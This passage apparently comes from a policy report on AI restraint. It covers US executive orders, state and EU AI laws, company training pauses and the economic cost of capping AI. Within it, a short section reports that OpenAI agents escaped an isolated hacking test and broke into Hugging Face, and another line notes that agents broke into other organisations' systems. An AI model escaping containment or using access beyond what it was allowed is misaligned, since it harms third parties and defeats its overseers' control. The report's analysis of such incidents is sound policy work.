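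Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member without a new ratification. They used this power to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. The United States and China would probably insist on keeping the vetoes that MIRI's draft gives them, because AI is so valuable to them. CFC makers, by contrast, had substitutes to sell by the time the limits tightened.

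## Federal AI policy in Washington, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to report on their most powerful models, a much lighter measure than a cap or a pause. President Trump revoked the order 448 days later, on his first day back in office.

### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a system.

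The order required owners of very large computing clusters, defined as those capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, to report the location and computing power of each cluster. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate events, or replicate itself. But the reporting rules did not stop a company from training or releasing a model, whatever the tests found. The order was a light restraint that mostly required paperwork. By comparison, MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs a hundred times smaller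 than those the order required companies to report.

### What ended and what survived

Before the 2024 election, a commentary from the think tank Brookings warned that American AI policy was especially vulnerable to a change of president because Congress had passed no comprehensive law and the White House had acted alone. Trump had promised to rescind Biden's AI order on his first day, and did so in Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

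Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any action that hindered that policy.

The reporting duty ended with the order because no permanent rule was in place. Commerce had proposed one in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. Brookings had called the duty one of the few legally binding transparency requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

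More of the guidance on the government's own use of AI survived. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda, and the office replaced both in April 2025. The new versions emphasized speed more but still required agencies to keep public inventories of their AI systems and take precautions with "high-impact" uses.

The Biden administration launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that its new duties included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Despite the change of name, it continued testing, and the number of companies taking part more than doubled. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind,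 Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### Chips

Export controls on AI chips restrain a rival more than the country imposing them, so they are not AI restraint as defined here. They are still useful evidence because both parties had supported them. Trump's first administration began the campaign to keep advanced chip technology from China, and Biden's greatly extended it. Brookings expected the controls to continue or tighten if Trump won.

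In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, without waiting for a new rulemaking.

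In 2025, with no election in between, the Trump administration made the controls on selling individual chips to China tighter than those it had inherited, and then looser. In April it began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and sales stopped. In July it told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

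### The attempt to block state laws

Several states passed AI laws while the federal government was withdrawing from regulation. Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, though Republicans controlled both chambers. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but failed after resistance from both parties, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026).

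In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Because such an order cannot cancel a state law, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

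The White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a proposed national framework, and in June a bipartisan draft bill combined federal rules for AI with a temporary suspension of some state laws. Neither had become law when Democrats won both chambers in November. Jones Walker now considers broad preemption much less likely, though the outgoing Congress could still attach it to a bill that has to pass before January.

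Stasavage argues that veto points protect whatever happens when nobody can agree, which fits the outcome for both federal and state rules. Congress could not agree on federal rules, so none replaced Biden's order, and the state laws stayed because Congress could not agree to remove them either.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

By the spring of 2026 the administration had begun to worry about AI systems that could find and exploit flaws in software, particularly Anthropic's Mythos models. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, but called the ceremony off about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already in the air.

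In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and give China the lead. Kahn (2026) writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also played a key role in lobbying against the order. Trump said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation".

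Trump signed the executive order anyway twelve days later, as Order 14409. The text was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* explains that the most significant difference was a cut in the maximum time the government had to examine a model before release, from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had complained that 90 days would slow them down.

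| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Report to the government, as a legal duty | Give the government access, if they choose |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the National Security Agency designates for their cyber capabilities |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
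| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. It also notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. The order provided no new money. Tanner and colleagues add that the order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, so it was unclear whether the government's most experienced model testers would see the models.

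### Eighteen days of compulsion

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that this administration's AI policy went no further than voluntary cooperation. The government went well beyond that on 12 June when, according to Anthropic, it directed the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took the models offline altogether. An Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

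Order 14409, issued ten days before the Commerce Department's directive, states that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. The directive did not violate the order, because Commerce probably relied on a different legal authority. A Just Security analysis identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis, since it lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that the flaws were minor and also present in other companies' models.

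Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

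The toughest federal restriction on frontier AI in these three years was an unpublished order to one company, Anthropic, and it lasted eighteen days. It limited who could use two of the company's models but did not stop it from training new ones. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that even this limited order undermined the administration's effort to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) makes the same point about foreign companies and governments, which learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. A longer restriction would have done more damage to that effort, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly.

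### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in which they were supposed to be isolated. The incident was a reasonable test of the view that restraint follows an alarming near miss. OpenAI paused some of its own training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

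On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

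Several of these companies were publicly asking for a slower pace by then, so the attack may not have caused the accord. The attack did not lead to a cap or a licensing rule in those eleven weeks, but it is too early to rule out either, since the Cuban missile crisis took ten months to produce a test ban.

### Talks with China

Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI several times. Kraus credits them with an agreement to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions and with official talks in Geneva. Brookings found it hard to imagine such talks continuing uninterrupted under Trump, and even harder to imagine the two countries agreeing on shared rules.

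In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

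Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where on 19 November they reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The public knows of it from Bessent, who described it to CNBC. The American government broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but no text defines "involved", so a commander who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets might satisfy it. It takes the weakest of the six legal forms described earlier, and if one government broke it, the other might have trouble proving the breach.

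During the same visit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it and be careful. These remarks can be reconciled with his other decisions. He has accepted talks, voluntary audits and a sudden order against a single company, which all leave him free to change his mind, but has resisted standing rules because they would limit that freedom.

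### Why the policy kept changing

The change of party best explains why Biden's 2023 order ended. Trump had campaigned against it, the Republican platform promised repeal, and he revoked it alongside dozens of orders on unrelated subjects, which suggests that he objected to who had signed it as much as to what it said. But party cannot explain why Trump then signed an order with some similar tasks in 2026, or why he both tightened and loosened the rules on chips. His supporters also disagree. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's movement urged him to make testing mandatory.

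The retreat from regulation began before Trump returned to office. Kraus considers his administration the main influence on other democracies, but notes that France proposed European rules for general-purpose AI and then opposed them about eighteen months later, in late 2023. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. In between, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former minister in Macron's government.

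That sequence suggests industry influence, and so does the telephone call on the morning of 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony the same day, and few episodes of lobbying leave such clear evidence. But the lobbyists gained only a twelve-day delay and, apparently, a shorter review. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while Anthropic has argued for strict controls on such sales. The Commerce Department also took Anthropic's best models off the market while Anthropic's competitors kept selling theirs.

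Competition with China is a surprisingly poor predictor of federal AI policy. Trump cited it when he postponed the June order, but it did not stop him from signing the order or from letting Nvidia sell China better chips. Defenders of those sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. If officials can cite the same rivalry to justify both withholding chips and selling them, they can use it mainly to support whatever they already prefer. The rivalry may still limit how much restraint Trump will accept. He has not accepted any standing rule that would slow all American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and nothing in the record suggests that he would.

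Trump could revoke Biden's order in an afternoon because of its weak legal form, though that does not explain why he wanted to. He also wanted to get rid of state AI laws, but for that he needed Congress, which refused. This is the most informative comparison in the record because the president and his general aim were the same while the legal obstacle differed. The comparison is imperfect, since governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups also defended the state laws.

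A federal statute might not have given Biden's policy the same protection. Under the export control act that Congress had passed, the executive branch could abandon the diffusion rule and impose the directive on Anthropic without asking Congress again. If a law only authorizes officials to restrain AI, their successors can decline to do so. A training cap would last through a hostile presidency only if Congress wrote the cap into the statute itself and kept funding its enforcement.

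### How much one country can show

A single change of president is far too little evidence to estimate the annual risk that an executive order on AI will be revoked. Executive Order 14110 lasted 1.23 years. If such orders faced a constant risk of revocation, that one observation would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average lifespan anywhere from four months to 48 years.

This record makes it easier to rule out explanations for why commitments last than to confirm one. Cross-party support did not keep the chip controls in place, and hostility to regulation did not stop the administration from forcing a company to withdraw its products. Low costs to industry did not save the 2023 order, although in arms control the less demanding promises were the ones that lasted. Almost nobody had yet made an investment that depended on the order.

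The parts of Biden's policy that lasted tended to be those that companies accepted voluntarily. Compulsory reporting ended at once, while CAISI's voluntary testing gained three more developers. Such testing can help a company find flaws before its customers do, and the company can tell them that the government has examined the model. A training cap would offer much less to the companies it restrained, except perhaps to one that expected to fall behind its competitors.

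## AI restraint in statutes, state laws, the EU and company pledges

The record outside the White House only partly supports the expectation that AI rules with a stronger legal form than Biden's executive order will last longer. Lawmakers in Brussels and Colorado postponed the expensive parts of their AI laws before any company had to obey them, and the governors of California and New York blocked the strictest provisions their legislatures had passed. Most of these laws do not meet this report's definition of AI restraint, because companies can still train whatever models they like. But many of the lobbies that would oppose a training cap also oppose these laws.

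### The EU's moving dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. The most expensive duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them. These duties were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

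In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. The Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. They now apply from 2 December 2027 or, for AI in products, 2 August 2028. The act stayed in force, and lawmakers could postpone the duties by changing dates, without having to vote against protecting job applicants.

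The EU's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, and the postponement took eight. Commissions led by Ursula von der Leyen proposed both, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in between.

The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, but there was other pressure too. Kraus notes that in the first half of 2025 Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in the rollout and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. That July, executives from more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

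The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared. Those that had spent money preparing for August 2026 gained nothing by it, and they may be slower to spend before December 2027. As in the flood-plain problem, if enough of them wait, lawmakers will again face a deadline that industry cannot meet.

The EU kept the original dates for its rules on the most capable models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations have had to assess and reduce the most serious risks. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are closer to AI restraint than anything in the high-risk rules. The rules for the most capable models probably survived because they affect a small number of developers, most of them American, while the high-risk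 duties affect thousands of European firms. Several of the largest developers had also signed a code of practice based on these rules. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether they would survive a decision to withdraw a popular model.

### What the governors blocked

The number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Very few deal with frontier models.

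California's SB 1047 would have been the strictest. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before the final vote in August 2024, its sponsor dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

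A year later he signed SB 53, which does not ban releasing dangerous models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier version also required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

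SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the first public dispute about it came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this. The law makes a company's published promises enforceable for as long as the company leaves them in place. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

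New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions after it passed. The legislature's version of June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's. Developers still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act applies from 1 January 2027, so it is still untested. Illinois also has a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

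Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for starting with transparency laws such as these because disclosure will provide the evidence for stricter rules later. Part of the reasoning is that laws are hard to undo, so legislators should be careful and put less in them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time for a second round of legislation.

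Colorado passed a demanding law on discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations, and a year later he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The law's duties were to apply from February 2026, but legislators delayed them to June 2026. In May 2026, before the duties took effect, legislators replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the reversal.

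The National Law Review now advises companies to keep preparing for state AI laws rather than pause in the hope that Congress will override them. Congress has become less likely to do so since the November elections, but Colorado's own legislators weakened that state's law.

In all of these cases, the demanding provisions failed before they took effect, so policy feedback had no time to create defenders for them. A training cap with a distant start date would be easier to pass but would have the same weakness. A cap that applied immediately would avoid this problem, and companies could comply at once by not starting larger training runs.

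### Does the legal form decide?

Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". Their study is mainly about how North Carolina governs its own use of AI, and draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 documents from 19 states. The claim about duration rests on a few federal, European and Canadian cases outside that collection. They find that in those cases, executive requirements to keep records of government AI systems appeared quickly and lasted. Rights based on executive documents also appeared quickly, but governments could revoke them. Rights in statutes took longer to create and were durable.

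| Rule | Legal form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories of AI systems | Executive order, backed by statute since 2022 | In place since 2020 |
| Appeal and human oversight for people affected by federal AI | Executive memorandum, 2024 | Kept in 2025 |
| Notice and opt-out for the same people | The same memorandum | Removed in 2025 |
| Canada's rules for its government's own AI | Executive directive | In place since 2019 |
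| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Applied on schedule |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Statute | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Statute | Replaced before it applied |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | In force since January 2026 |

The federal memorandum is the best test of whether legal form determines which commitments last, because it included two rights with the same legal form: a right to appeal and a right to be told that an agency was using AI on them. The Trump administration's replacement kept the right to appeal and removed the right to be told, so something other than legal form must have decided which one survived. The EU cases also suggest this, because some duties in a single statute started on time and others did not.

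Gaikwad and colleagues classify statutory rights as durable even though they cite the EU delay. The postponed duty is still in the law and may apply in December 2027, but someone rejected for a job by an algorithm in early 2027 will not have the protection the law had promised by then.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated companies, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, while the directive on the government's own systems remains. This contrast is weaker evidence about durability than it looks. The bill never became law, so its lapse, like the American failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, was a failure to adopt a commitment rather than to keep one. The directive also has no industry campaigning against it.

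Part of a rule tends to survive when more people have to agree to change it. Biden's reporting duty for AI companies was gone in a day. Opponents of the EU's high-risk rules had to win over the European Parliament and a large majority of the 27 member governments, and they got a delay. Colorado's replacement law still gives people notice, a way to correct errors and human review.

Governments can also leave a rule in force but do little to implement it. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements that found public records confirming implementation for fewer than 40% of them.

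A useful distinction for AI restraint is between a duty placed on an agency and a right that someone outside the government can enforce. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people affected by AI, but specifies in the same document that it creates no enforceable right. If only federal officials could enforce a training cap, a president who disliked it could leave it unenforced. Congress could instead let competing AI companies sue a developer that exceeded the cap. Competitors would have the money and motive to sue, and American courts already recognise lost business as an injury.

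### Company pledges and pauses

A company's voluntary pledge has no legal form. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

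Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's executive order. But the company never announced a pause under it, so the pledge may have been easy to keep.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to make the argument about competitors. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This assumes Anthropic is right that it is safer than its rivals, and each rival could believe the same about itself. Even if Anthropic is right, the argument doesn't count against a law that stopped all the companies, because such a law would not give a less careful company the lead, at least within the countries it covered.

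After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned frontier run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
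| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

None of the summer pauses stopped all training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller experiments that continued while the largest run was on hold. When that run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed outside cyber tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments were on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

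OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

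OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what would count as safe enough to restart, and the completed pauses lasted weeks at most. They show that a company will stop briefly to repair its security, but they are little evidence of whether it would stay stopped for a year while competitors advanced. The new safeguards may slow development for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

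Anthropic's November delay is more interesting because no incident prompted it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Another commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily check.

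Amodei does not want the delay to become a halt. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation eleven days before he announced the delay, and its new shareholders may be less patient with another delay.

He has also promised a small standing limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the wait would take up about 12% of each cycle, but if AI shortened the cycle to one month, it would take up nearly half. A fixed wait restrains development more as development speeds up, but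 it also becomes harder to keep, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

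## Forgone gains, recessions and the price of restraint

Published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth differ more than a hundredfold, so nobody can say with confidence how much growth a country would give up by capping AI.

Restraint has three costs, and different people bear them. Everyone loses some of the income that better AI would have produced. Builders, electricians and equipment makers lose work if companies stop investing in data centres. Shareholders and pension savers lose money when AI companies' share prices fall. The first and third costs overlap because share prices reflect the profits investors expect companies to make, so adding them would count part of the loss twice.

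### Income that never arrives

The best-known low estimate is from Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, multiplies the share of economic tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024) he put the first number at 4.6% within ten years and the second at about 14%, which gives

0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

or roughly 0.06 percentage points a year. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The effect on GDP would be somewhat larger, at 1.1–1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Two years of rapid technical progress have not changed his mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, gives his latest productivity figure as about 0.55% over ten years.

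*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied the same method to data on how people use its Claude models and got 0.7–1.8 points a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, projects total growth of 10–20% a year, according to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces the US government's official budget forecasts, assumes only 0.1 points a year, according to AEI.

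*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and other groups to forecast US growth, first as they actually expected it and then assuming that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, or 3.3% if AI progress was that rapid.

| Forecast | What AI adds to annual growth |
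|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.06 points of productivity |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points |
| OECD economists cited by Karger and colleagues | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity |
| Anthropic | 0.7–1.8 points of productivity |
| Median economist in the survey, if progress is rapid | 0.8 points above the main forecast |
| Amodei | Enough to bring total growth to 10–20% |

A country that capped training would lose only part of any gain in the table. Acemoglu's estimate mostly covers firms adopting tools similar to existing ones, which a cap would let them keep, so on his view restraint would cause almost no economic loss. Anthropic's estimate is much higher, but it is also based on how people use existing models, so a cap would probably leave most of that gain in place. Amodei's projection and the survey's rapid scenario depend on systems that a cap could prevent.

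Advances in AI may not settle whether restraint is worth the forgone gains. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Two governments could therefore agree on what the next generation of AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it is worth giving up.

Suppose growth would be 3% a year without restraint, and restraint removes r points of it. After five years, output is lower by

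1 − ((1.03 − r) / 1.03)^5

with r written as a decimal. The dollar figures below assume an economy of $31 trillion and 340 million people at the start.

| Growth lost each year | Output after 5 years | Loss per person in year 5 | Output after 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5% lower | $500 | 1.1% lower |
| 0.5 points | 2.4% lower | $2,500 | 5.2% lower |
| 1.5 points | 7.1% lower | $7,500 | 14.9% lower |

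Even in the bottom row, the economy is 7.7% larger after five years than when the restraint began, so most people would be a little richer. To notice the loss, they would have to compare their lives with those in a country without the restraint. They might do so if a country outside the agreement raced ahead and its citizens visibly prospered.

The example is also relevant to how fast the temptation to quit would grow, which determined how long restraint held in the earlier constructed example. With a steady loss of half a point of growth each year, the annual sum forgone grows by 37% in the fourth year, 28% in the fifth and 13% in the eleventh, so it keeps rising but at a slowing percentage rate. If AI would have made economic growth accelerate, as Amodei expects, that rate might not slow.

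The losses would probably also start small, because firms have barely begun to use the AI they have. Bloom and his co-authors found that about 70% of firms use AI, but that executives who use it average only an hour and a half a week. Firms could keep finding uses for existing systems for years after a cap took effect. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have begun to arrive, and told Fortune (2026) that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its recent average. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), an Economist article in The Nightly, says the evidence that AI was responsible is thin.

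### Investment that stops

The loss of investment would be obvious immediately. When a data centre planned for a specific site is cancelled, the contractor loses work and the county loses tax revenue it was expecting. Politicians already warn of lost investment when they oppose much lighter rules. Gizmodo quotes President Trump warning in November 2025 that state regulation was threatening AI investment, which he called a "Growth Engine".

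The headline figures overstate how much of American growth comes from this investment, because much of the equipment is imported and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. An economist at the St. Louis Federal Reserve explains in ColoradoBiz that if a US shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, US GDP mostly records the $500 difference. The same applies to imported servers.

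The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted imports and found that technology investment contributed about 20% of GDP growth in the first nine months of that year. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) made a similar correction at the Federal Reserve Board in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures for two later quarters. Knightley (2026) gives another estimate in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING.

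| Period | Estimate | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| January–March 2026 | Soto and colleagues | About 1.2 points | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Year to June 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

None of these figures isolates AI, because they include ordinary office computers and software. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment make up only about a third of the property and equipment owned by Amazon, the biggest spender. The figures also don't show what would happen if the investment stopped. Knightley thinks the technology boom has displaced other business investment, some of which would return when builders, electricity and credit became available.

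Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies kept spending at the 2026 level, the contribution would drop to zero even though construction continued. If they cut spending, GDP would fall. Plan A, which lets countries keep building data centres, would avoid most of this cost, while a ban on new data centres would incur all of it.

Other countries would share the loss. In 2025 the United States imported its servers largely from Mexico and Vietnam, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips inside them. The governments of all three would have reason to lobby Washington to lift the restraint, and Washington would need their help to control chip supplies.

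### Shares and pensions

Knightley reports that American households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI accounts for only part of this increase. The richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom three-fifths hold 15%. A fall in AI shares would therefore hurt the rich most. That might make it easier for a government to accept, but the rich are also better at getting politicians' attention.

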